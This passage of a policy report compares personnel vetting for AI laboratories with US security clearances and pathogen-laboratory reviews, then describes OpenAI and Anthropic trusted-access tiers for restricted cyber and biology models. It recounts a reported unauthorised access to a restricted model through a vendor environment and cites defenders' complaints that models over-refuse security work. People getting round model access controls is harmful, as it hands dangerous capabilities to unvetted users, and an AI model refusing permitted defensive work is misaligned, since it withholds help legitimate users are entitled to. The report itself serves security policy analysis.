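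None of the three documents estimates how much such a programme would cost. In the cost-effectiveness ranking by Gekker and colleagues, "cost" covered organisational effort, coordination and difficulty as well as money. Fourteen workshop participants scored the proposals, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The ranking can help set priorities, but a laboratory could not use it to work out a budget.

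Government involvement could cause long delays. The US personnel vetting system had more than 725,000 investigations pending in June 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. That backlog was an unusually public failure of an older system, and a programme for a few hundred AI staff would be far smaller. Still, a researcher who waits months for clearance may take another job. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if the laboratory adds other controls. For example, a new tester could start with a released model, or work alongside a colleague who has passed the check.

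Delay also threatens the Task Force's plan to let laboratories activate SL5 within six months. A company can change network permissions in a day, but interviewing hundreds of staff and their referees takes longer. It would therefore have to vet people well before they needed access, and pay for checks on some who never got it. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 as a whole to take more than five years, which would miss the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

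The documents offer no results showing that staff vetted by sensitivity level betray their employers less often. Such results would be slow to appear. If 1 in 1,000 people were malicious insiders, a group of 200 unvetted weight custodians would contain none about 82% of the time, so a laboratory's clean record would be weak evidence that its vetting works. Laboratories could learn much sooner from other measures, such as how long checks take, how often interviews reveal something the disclosure form left out, and how many harmless people lose a role because of a mistake. They could pool those figures without naming anyone or revealing how their investigators work.

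## How US clearances and pathogen laboratories review people over time

The Security Level 5 standard models its disclosure form on the one for US security clearances, and an AI laboratory could also borrow from the rules for scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. Both systems keep reviewing people after granting them access. Clearance reviews rely on reports from the holders and automated searches of records. Pathogen laboratories combine an FBI check with their own reviews, which involve supervisors and colleagues more than clearance reviews do.

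### What clearance holders must report

The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for US clearances as the government's Security Executive Agent. Directive 3, in force since June 2017, lists what clearance holders must report, and agencies can add requirements. Holders of higher clearances, up to Top Secret, must report more.

| Subject | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
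| Private travel abroad | Itinerary and approval beforehand | The same |
| Close or continuing foreign contacts | Report | Report |
| Foreign business, bank accounts and property | Not listed | Report |
| Debt | Bankruptcy, or any debt over 120 days late | The same, and other financial anomalies |
| Windfalls | Not listed | Any unusual gain of $10,000 or more |
| Household | Not listed | Marriage, a live-in partner, or a foreign flatmate after 30 days |
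| Arrests, attempted blackmail, alcohol or drug treatment | Report | Report |

Clearance holders must report foreign contacts that involve affection, personal obligation or an exchange of personal information, but not casual contacts. After the first report, they need to update it only if the relationship changes significantly. The directive defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so a close friend with a green card counts, although export law would not treat that friend as a foreign person.

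As far as is publicly known, Linwei Ding never held a clearance. If he had, he would have needed approval for his five-month trip to China at either level. He would have had to report involvement in a foreign business as such only if he held a Top Secret clearance. Neither level's list includes an ordinary second job with an American company, so a laboratory worried about domestic rivals would have to add that requirement.

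Clearance holders must also report warning signs in each other, including unexplained wealth, heavy debt, alcohol abuse, misuse of computer systems, unwillingness to follow security rules, and apparent mental health problems that might affect someone's ability to protect secrets. A colleague can easily notice some of these, such as drinking at work, but can only guess at others.

### How officials weigh a person's record

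After a report about someone who holds a clearance, officials decide whether the person keeps it by applying the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers.

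The official considers favourable and unfavourable information together, an approach known as the whole-person concept. The factors include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, whether they acted voluntarily, whether someone could use the conduct to put pressure on them, and whether it is likely to happen again. Each guideline also lists circumstances that reduce the concern. For example, a debt matters less if it followed a divorce or a medical emergency and the person is keeping to a repayment plan. An outside job matters less if the security office has reviewed it and found no conflict, or if the person gave it up when told it posed a conflict.

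In clearance reviews, dishonesty is harder to excuse than most of the problems people hide. People who refuse to answer an investigator's lawful questions truthfully normally lose their clearance, and reporting a problem voluntarily counts in a person's favour. Officials may not draw a negative conclusion solely because someone has had mental health counselling, or act solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart.

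Officials can let a person keep a clearance with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access, regular financial statements or counselling sessions. An AI laboratory could use similar conditions to keep employing a good engineer while limiting what they could take. But Directive 4 tells officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. That rule makes sense for an agency that fears one spy more than many mistaken refusals, but it means some harmless people lose access.

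### From periodic reviews to automated checks

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most US government background investigations. Clearance holders used to go five or ten years between investigations, a system that DCSA (2022) said continuous vetting would replace. Computers search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while a person remains eligible, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. If a search produces an alert, DCSA checks whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts before an official decides about the clearance.

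DCSA's director described two early successes in Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). One alert revealed an employee's arrest warrant for attempted murder and assault five and a half years before the next scheduled review. Another came three days after enrolment and concerned a person under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation, whose next review might have been eight years away.

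In both cases another authority already suspected the person, and the system passed on the information sooner. But few US databases would have held any record of Ding's work for start-ups in Beijing and Shanghai.

The searches catch people who fail to report their own problems. DCSA received 19,000 alerts about 14,000 cleared contractors during part of the 2021 fiscal year, according to ClearanceJobs, a trade site. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money. More than half of the contractors, about 8,000, had not reported the issue first, though some may have misunderstood the rules or expected to report later.

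DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors in national security posts instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level, under a policy that DCSA (2026) announced in May. Investigators can now spend their time on people who trigger alerts. But someone whose problems leave no record may go years without an interview unless a colleague reports them.

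### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018. GAO cited problems with computer systems and a lack of performance measures. The government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 the same year, but the computer problems have persisted.

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's latest account to Congress, reported in February that the Defense Department had planned to finish a new system for background investigations in 2019 and now aims for the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The department spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems up to 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said delays to the new system had disrupted continuous vetting.

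The number of alerts that DCSA and other agencies had to review grew from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of 2025. The number awaiting a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials responsible for the reform. ExecutiveGov reported that DCSA has also struggled to reach some of the people who trigger alerts.

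A laboratory would need to plan for following up alerts. The 14,000 contractors with alerts in 2021 made up about 6% of cleared contractors. At that rate, the imaginary laboratory of 5,000 staff would have 300 people to follow up in the same period, or 12 if it enrolled only its 200 weight custodians.

Vetting has recently become faster. Czyz told Congress that in early 2025 the whole process took an average of 206 days for the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114. The investigation phase fell from 157 days in mid-2025 to 67 a year later for the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The average was 82 days when the slowest cases were included.

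Coverage is uneven outside the most sensitive posts. GAO's *Federal Workforce* cites the Performance Accountability Council as saying that agencies had enrolled all national security personnel in continuous vetting. By June 2026 enrolment had reached 78% of the wider workforce covered by the reform, but only 54% of people in "public trust" posts, which carry responsibility without affecting national security. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" because of delays in improving the checks.

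These measures show how fast the system works, how many people it covers and how many alerts it produces, but not how many spies it misses.

### How pathogen laboratories decide who is suitable

US law restricts access to "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Anyone who needs access gives fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which carries out a security risk assessment by searching databases for disqualifying facts. These include a conviction or pending charge for a serious crime, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable military discharge and involvement with terrorism. The law also excludes citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Approval lasts for up to three years, after which the person needs a new assessment.

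This check is narrower than a clearance investigation. Most people who pass have shown only that they are in none of the forbidden categories. The FBI does not interview an applicant's former supervisors or weigh a debt against a good work record.

Rules adopted in 2012 therefore require a second review for access to Tier 1 agents, those most open to deliberate misuse, which include anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. The laboratory must assess a person's suitability before giving them access and continue to monitor it afterwards. Staff must report anything that could affect their own or a colleague's ability to handle the agents safely or protect them from theft. The laboratory trains them in what to report and what happens after a report.

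Each institution designs its own procedure. One may rely on references and interviews, while another also asks for a doctor's opinion. Local managers know the work and see people every day, so they may notice changes that no database records. But they may also be friends of the person under review, or reluctant to lose their only specialist in a field.

### The case of Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the person responsible was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who developed anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no jury heard the evidence. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent. The Justice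 Department closed the case in 2010.

Investigators had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government cleared him and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million. His case shows that suspicion can harm an innocent researcher, even when it follows a real attack.

A panel of behavioural experts led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later studied Ivins's sealed medical records, with a federal court's permission. Its 2011 report described psychiatric treatment that began before the Army institute hired him in 1980. According to the panel, he had stalked a woman he knew from his time as a researcher, broken into sorority houses and, in 2000, told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that his history should have kept him from getting a clearance and working with anthrax, and that officials could have discovered it by following up on his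 medical records. It also thought the history supported the Justice Department's case against him.

The panel never met Ivins, and it knew before it began that the FBI blamed him. Both facts make it easier to find a pattern in his old medical file. But the panel's criticism of the vetting does not depend on whether he sent the letters, because a man who has told a counsellor about a plan to poison somebody should not have unsupervised access to anthrax.

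The FBI's risk assessment did not exist when the Army hired Ivins, and it might not have stopped him. He had no criminal conviction, and he had seen a psychiatrist voluntarily, which does not count as commitment to an institution. A clearance investigator who read his records would have had more evidence to consider. A system for colleagues to report concerns might also have provided evidence, since he had written about his paranoid thoughts in emails to a friend from work. Unlike Ding, Ivins had a worrying history before he was hired, so his case supports a deeper check at entry as well as later review.

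The scientific evidence against him was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. Investigators compared genetic variants and concluded that the spores in the letters came from a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a National Academies committee found that the spores were consistent with that source, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where they came from. The committee did not judge Ivins's guilt. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including his late nights in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted.

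### Why the biosecurity board opposed a national programme

After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a national personnel reliability programme. Such programmes already covered people who worked with nuclear weapons and typically combined background investigations, medical and psychological evaluation, drug tests and constant observation by supervisors.

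The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended against it in 2009. The board found too little evidence that these measures reliably identify dangerous insiders to justify the burden on laboratories. It feared that a demanding programme would drive scientists out of research on vaccines and treatments. It preferred strengthening the existing FBI assessment and encouraging a culture in which scientists took responsibility for each other's conduct and felt able to raise concerns.

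The government compromised in the 2012 rules, which spared most select-agent researchers the extra review. Letting each laboratory design its own review made results harder to compare, because "suitable" may mean different things at different institutions.

The board's argument has some force for AI laboratories, which also depend on scarce researchers who can work elsewhere. But weak evidence for a measure does not show that it fails, particularly when attacks are so rare. A laboratory could reasonably adopt measures that impose little burden, such as a confidential reporting channel, on less evidence than it would require for compulsory psychiatric evaluation.

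### Whether personality tests would help

Some writers on AI security suggest that laboratories also use psychological questionnaires to monitor staff. They hope this would help spot people with traits such as narcissism or a lack of empathy before those people do harm.

Martin and Mercer associate such traits with only a slightly higher risk, and they call the evidence on the origins of insider risk "flimsy". Even if a trait raised a person's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, almost everyone with it would be harmless. Applicants can also guess which answers an employer wants, and a manipulative person may be better at this than an honest one. Researchers have few cases to study because companies rarely publicise them.

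This evidence does not justify rejecting an applicant because of a personality score, but the case against examining what someone has done is much weaker. The troubling facts in Ivins's file were burglaries, stalking and a stated plan to kill. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 similarly lets officials consider violent, paranoid or deceitful behaviour without a formal diagnosis, and says they should consult a qualified mental health professional.

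Even a review of conduct can discourage people from seeking help. A researcher who believes that seeing a therapist will end their career may avoid treatment and so become a greater risk. A laboratory can make this less likely by keeping its counselling service separate from its security team. Counsellors would pass on information only about threats of serious harm, and staff would know about this exception in advance. The laboratory can also offer help with debt, stress or drinking before these become security matters.

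### One engineer over four years

Hannah is an imaginary US citizen who works at an AI laboratory and holds a Secret clearance for its government projects. She also owns a third of a small software company run by a friend. Over four years, the company gains a foreign investor, she falls behind on a family debt, the laboratory promotes her, and she resigns. The table compares the clearance rules with those a pathogen laboratory would apply to a scientist in the same position.

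| Event | Clearance holder's duty | Automated search | Tier 1 pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investor | Report any close contact that develops | Probably finds nothing | No effect on the FBI check; a report if it could affect security |
| Family debt | Report if her own debt is over 120 days late | Probably produces an alert | No effect on the FBI check; a report if it could affect security |
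| Promotion | New investigation and a longer list of things to report | Continues | Suitability review before first access to a Tier 1 agent |
| Resignation | None listed | Finds nothing | Laboratory ends her access and notifies the regulator |

**In year one**, a fund in Singapore buys a small stake in the company. Hannah's clearance level does not require her to report foreign business, but one of the fund's partners begins to message her about their families and her career. That exchange of personal information makes the relationship reportable. The security office reviews her report and lets her keep her shares, provided she leaves dealings with the fund to her friend. If she had said nothing, the office would probably not have known, because private companies seldom publish full lists of their investors.

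**In year two,** Hannah borrows money to pay her mother's hospital bills and falls more than 120 days behind. She reports the debt before an alert arrives and shows that she has agreed a repayment plan. Because the cause was outside her control and she has acted responsibly, an official lets her keep the clearance and asks for financial statements every six months. If her mother had taken out the loan instead, Hannah would have had no late debt to report and a search of her credit record would have found nothing, but somebody who knew about the family's trouble could still have offered her money.

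In year three, the laboratory offers Hannah a post in which she could copy model weights, and it requires a Top Secret clearance. The fund now owns most of the software company, so she must report her involvement in a foreign business. The investigator considers this together with her debt. Neither had been serious enough for her to lose her Secret clearance, but an investor who could pay off her loan could put pressure on her. She agrees to sell her shares and reports the $40,000 from the sale, because it exceeds the $10,000 threshold for unusual gains. During the investigation, she works with released models and has no access to weights.

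In year four, Hannah resigns to join a competitor. Directive 3 does not list resignation among the events a holder must report, and her eligibility may outlast the job. The Performance Accountability Council says the Defense Department's count of eligible people includes some who have already left. The laboratory therefore has to act on its own records. It cancels her access to weights the same day, collects her devices and searches her file transfers for the previous three months, as it does for everyone who leaves such a post. The search finds nothing unusual.

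## Verified access to restricted cyber and biology models

Hannah's employer could interview her, search her file transfers and ask colleagues about her. An AI developer that gives outsiders access to a restricted model knows much less about them, because it has only their documents, account details and requests to the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity, and both have begun to offer something similar in biology. Security professionals need special access because much of their work looks like an attack. A tester may write code that exploits a software flaw to prove that the flaw is dangerous, and a thief may write similar code to steal. AI developers often can't tell from the request which of them sent it, so they try to establish who is asking.

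### From chosen partners to open applications

Anthropic began by choosing organisations itself. Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to CloudEagle's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

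OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, and was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI introduced the current tiers in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

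Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October it split its application scheme, described in *Cyber Verification Program*, into three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models with safeguards that vary by tier. Only selected institutions could use a Mythos model in April, but by autumn bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to the companies responsible, could apply for access with a passport and a selfie.

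| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | Individuals and organisations | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Organisations | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Similar work to Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
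| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

### What applicants have to prove

Individuals who apply to OpenAI need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device for signing in. The key prevents a thief from using a vetted researcher's access with only a stolen password. Applicants then go through a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks for a physical identity document and sometimes a live selfie, and an outside company, Persona, runs the check, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

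When an organisation applies, most of the questions are about the employer. OpenAI asks about the organisation, its contact person and its intended use, then checks the contact's identity and basic company details. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it also asks for evidence of the work. An in-house team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

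Organisations applying for Anthropic's upper two tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks. Anthropic therefore relies on each employer to vet its own people, and an employer that does so carelessly could still make the attestation.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives further grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A firm could be refused on these grounds even if all its staff are honest, because Anthropic is judging the whole organisation. The export order of June 2026 depended instead on each user's immigration status.

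Both companies ask applicants to state their purpose. Anyone can write a plausible description of defensive work, so the statement is weak evidence when someone applies. It becomes more useful once the person has access, because the company can then compare it with what they ask the model to do.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each of those applications in depth with the US government.

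### Who can use GPT-6 Astra for cyber work

In September 2026 OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. By 30 November it was offering the model, with fewer refusals, to any organisation approved for Daybreak Red. The table gives the rules for Astra and some related models.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
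| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, if OpenAI separately approves the organisation for this model |

Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have access as an exception. Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns on Daybreak for chosen staff or projects, and some safeguards can still block requests after that. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup. Organisations that connect their own software to this model must do so from approved network addresses.

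In an internal test of earlier models, OpenAI measured how often they complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests under its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. These results support reserving the stricter checks for Red, because Blue would have given a dishonest user very little beyond what the public could get, while Red would have given them a great deal.

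### Logging and losing access

A security firm's requests to a model may describe flaws that its clients have not yet fixed. If the model's developer stores these requests, someone who steals them could learn how to attack those clients. Not storing them would avoid this risk, but might leave the developer unable to work out later what a malicious user obtained.

Anthropic mostly favours keeping records. It requires participants to let it retain their data, and by default its staff review requests that an automated system flags. Some organisations have an exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI handles data retention in a separate agreement. If it has agreed to keep none of an organisation's data, the organisation must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

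Both companies can withdraw access at their discretion. Individual Blue users can also lose approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a suitable key registered. OpenAI then makes them verify their identity again, and its support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

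OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again. The company apologised but did not say how many people lost access, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

The published rules rely more on events than on regular reviews. Organisations must tell OpenAI if important details in their application change, and Anthropic may review a member at any time, but neither company sets a review interval like the 18 months in the SL5 draft. Members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, without fresh approval for the current models, so some organisations hold that access because of a decision Anthropic made before the tier existed.

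### Restricted models for biology

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, at first only to qualifying business customers in the United States. The Decoder reported that these customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

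Organisations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general-purpose models can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, where they describe themselves and their intended use. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, in which the company also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI pays the access costs of vetted developers working on pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

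In September, Anthropic announced a biology access programme for Mythos 5.1, developed with the US government. It expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. IntuitionLabs described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. Approval for cyber work doesn't help a biologist, because the Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place at every tier.

GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's two schemes for less restricted general models are open only to organisations, so a biologist working alone has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue. One reason to limit access to organisations is that a university or drug company can show it has biosafety staff and secure laboratories, while a person at home usually cannot. But approving an institution may leave its individual researchers unvetted. The FBI checks people who need access to listed dangerous pathogens. A researcher who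 only asks a model about these pathogens may never need that check, and the developer may know only where the researcher works.

### Approving a person or an organisation

When a developer approves an individual, it has checked their passport and can link every request to them, but it usually cannot see what they do elsewhere. Approving the organisation draws on what managers and colleagues notice, as reviews at pathogen laboratories do, but this helps only if the employer acts on what they notice.

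OpenAI's contract gives employers good reason to be careful. They may share access only with staff who have a valid need for it, and they are responsible for everything done with their approved credentials. They must report suspected misuse immediately. If someone breaks the programme's terms and a third party is harmed, the employer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on liability don't apply.

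Limiting the number of people with access helps where those incentives fail. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the people whom organisations choose would misuse the model. The chance of including at least one of them is 2.5% for a team of 25, 7% for a team of 75, and over 99% for a company that gives access to 5,000 employees. However, the limits apply to each organisation separately. Two hundred full teams of 75 would contain 15,000 people, about 15 of whom would misuse the model at the same rate.

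Anthropic's rules also discourage organisations from leaving old permissions in place. An organisation with Red Team Access can add only members of the team named in its application, and every administrator counts towards its limit on the number of people. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it removes enough people.

### The reported use of Mythos Preview through a vendor

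In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group, which communicated in a private Discord channel, gained access by guessing the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, said one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly based its guess on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

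Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (quoted in Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*) and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. It did not confirm in either statement that the group had used the model, so the account rests on press reports that no court has tested.

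The reports describe the insider as a contractor for Anthropic, not an employee of a Glasswing partner, so the incident doesn't show that a partner chose its staff badly. It does cast doubt on the assumption that access given to an approved organisation will stay with the people it chooses. If Bloomberg's account is right, an unapproved group got in with help from one member's legitimate access to a vendor's systems.

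A deeper background check on the contractor might have found nothing, since the published accounts mention no earlier misconduct. Checking every user against a list of approved names would probably have been more effective, because knowing the model's address would then not have been enough to use it. Somebody would have had to update the list whenever a person joined or left, but that would have been little work when only a few dozen organisations were supposed to have the model. However, an approved contractor could still have submitted requests for friends.

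The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story, about two weeks later. It had not used the model for cyberattacks, so software that looks for harmful requests might have found nothing to flag. To detect these unauthorised users, Anthropic would have had to look for unfamiliar accounts as well as suspicious requests.

### An independent researcher applies

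Marta, an imaginary security researcher, has no employer and lives on bug bounties. She has found a flaw in a popular email program and wants a model's help to confirm that it is dangerous.

**At OpenAI**, she takes out a paid plan, buys a physical key, registers a second way to sign in, saves her recovery codes and then verifies her identity. If OpenAI approves her for Daybreak Blue, she can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals to study the flaw and check a possible fix. She can use Astra only with standard safeguards. She cannot apply for Red, so she cannot use OpenAI's specialised cyber models.

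**At Anthropic**, she shows her passport, takes a selfie and describes her work. Defense Access lets her use a Mythos model to confirm the flaw, but not to develop a full exploit. It covers bug bounty research she does independently. If the email company hires her to test its software, she needs separate approval for client work.

Two applicants to an earlier, single-tier version of Anthropic's programme were approved quickly. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning, applied under their own name, and was approved by the afternoon. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described waiting a few days for approval, which still did not cover writing ransomware. These are only two cases, both reported by people who were approved.

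In an afternoon, a developer can confirm Marta's identity, unless she is using a stolen one, but can't learn whether she will report the flaw for a bounty or sell it to criminals. The developer could ask for links to vulnerabilities she has reported before. This would take little effort and provide some evidence of honest conduct, but it would exclude beginners and researchers whose past clients insist on secrecy.

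If Marta wants help writing exploits, she could set up a company and apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. A recent public credit in the company's name for finding a vulnerability might be enough evidence of its work. Without that credit or an accreditation, the company would need to be at least a year old and have two certified testers, so she would have to find a colleague. The company must also attest that it carries out background checks, so if Marta is its only employee, she would be vouching for herself.

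### Whether the schemes shut out small defenders

Many defenders have complained that frontier models refuse legitimate security work too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Access programmes are supposed to help with this, but large organisations qualify more easily. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Cisco among the early members of OpenAI's programme. Such companies have certificates, audit reports and staff who can spend days on an application, while a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may have none of these.

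OpenAI has conceded part of the complaint, writing that "too many defenders still lack access" to models that could help them. It has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups that include local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Both companies can also point out that individuals may apply for their lower tiers, and that the public models already handle routine work such as reviewing code.

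Subsidies make access cheaper but don't make it easier to qualify, so they will help a community bank with a security team and a small budget more than a skilled tester with no certificates.

Small organisations can also benefit without gaining access themselves. OpenAI has a partnership with 16 major security providers, CyberScoop reported. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, a security firm can use a restricted model for a customer, who receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A small water company could have its systems checked this way without its employees being vetted, though it would have to pay the firm and trust it with knowledge of its weaknesses. The arrangement does little for researchers like Marta, who sell the same skills as the firm.

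Better safeguards would reduce the need for vetting, because Anthropic wouldn't have to vet people who can do honest work with the public model. Anthropic said in September that its newest cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because it now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits.

### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The rules for Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program cover customers, so they don't settle who would vet these evaluators. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models, internal records and staff discussions, so the risk is closer to that of an employee than a customer.

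OpenAI says it has given GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies for testing, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Here the developer can rely on governments to vet their own staff. A private evaluation firm may have fewer powers to investigate its employees, and the developer would have to decide whether the firm's checks were good enough.

Letting the laboratory vet evaluators itself would create a conflict of interest, because it could keep out a critic by rejecting them as a security risk without giving reasons. Leaving the decision entirely to the evaluator's employer would make the laboratory accept people it has not checked. Instead, the employer could check identity and past conduct, and ask about shares in AI companies or job offers from them, while the laboratory sets the same access limits as for its own testers. An independent reviewer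 could settle any objection to a particular evaluator.

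## Fellowships and courses that train AI safety researchers

Many people who evaluate frontier models began on a short course or fellowship. ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills used in AI safety research, lists former participants at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, all of which test such models. People join these training programmes before any laboratory has a reason to investigate them, and several programmes recruit beginners.

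### How trainees get in

BlueDot Impact's online courses introduce newcomers to AI safety. ARENA, which is more demanding, expected to accept around 30 people for the session that began in October 2026 and chose them with an application form, a coding assessment and a video interview. Participants build and train language models, then learn to test models for dangerous behaviour.

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a longer research fellowship in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Applicants to the winter 2027 programme wrote two long answers, took a 20-minute reasoning test and named two referees. Those who advanced in the experimental research track took further assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, often after an interview or a trial task.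 MATS says it contacts referees for only some of the candidates who reach the second stage.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to spend four months on a safety project supervised by the company's researchers. Constellation, which runs the fellows' workspace in Berkeley, manages the applications and interviews. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected start of the next cohort. The table compares the three programmes, using Anthropic's terms for the cohorts from July 2026.

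| | ARENA | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4–5 weeks | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Number of places | About 30 | Not stated | Not stated |
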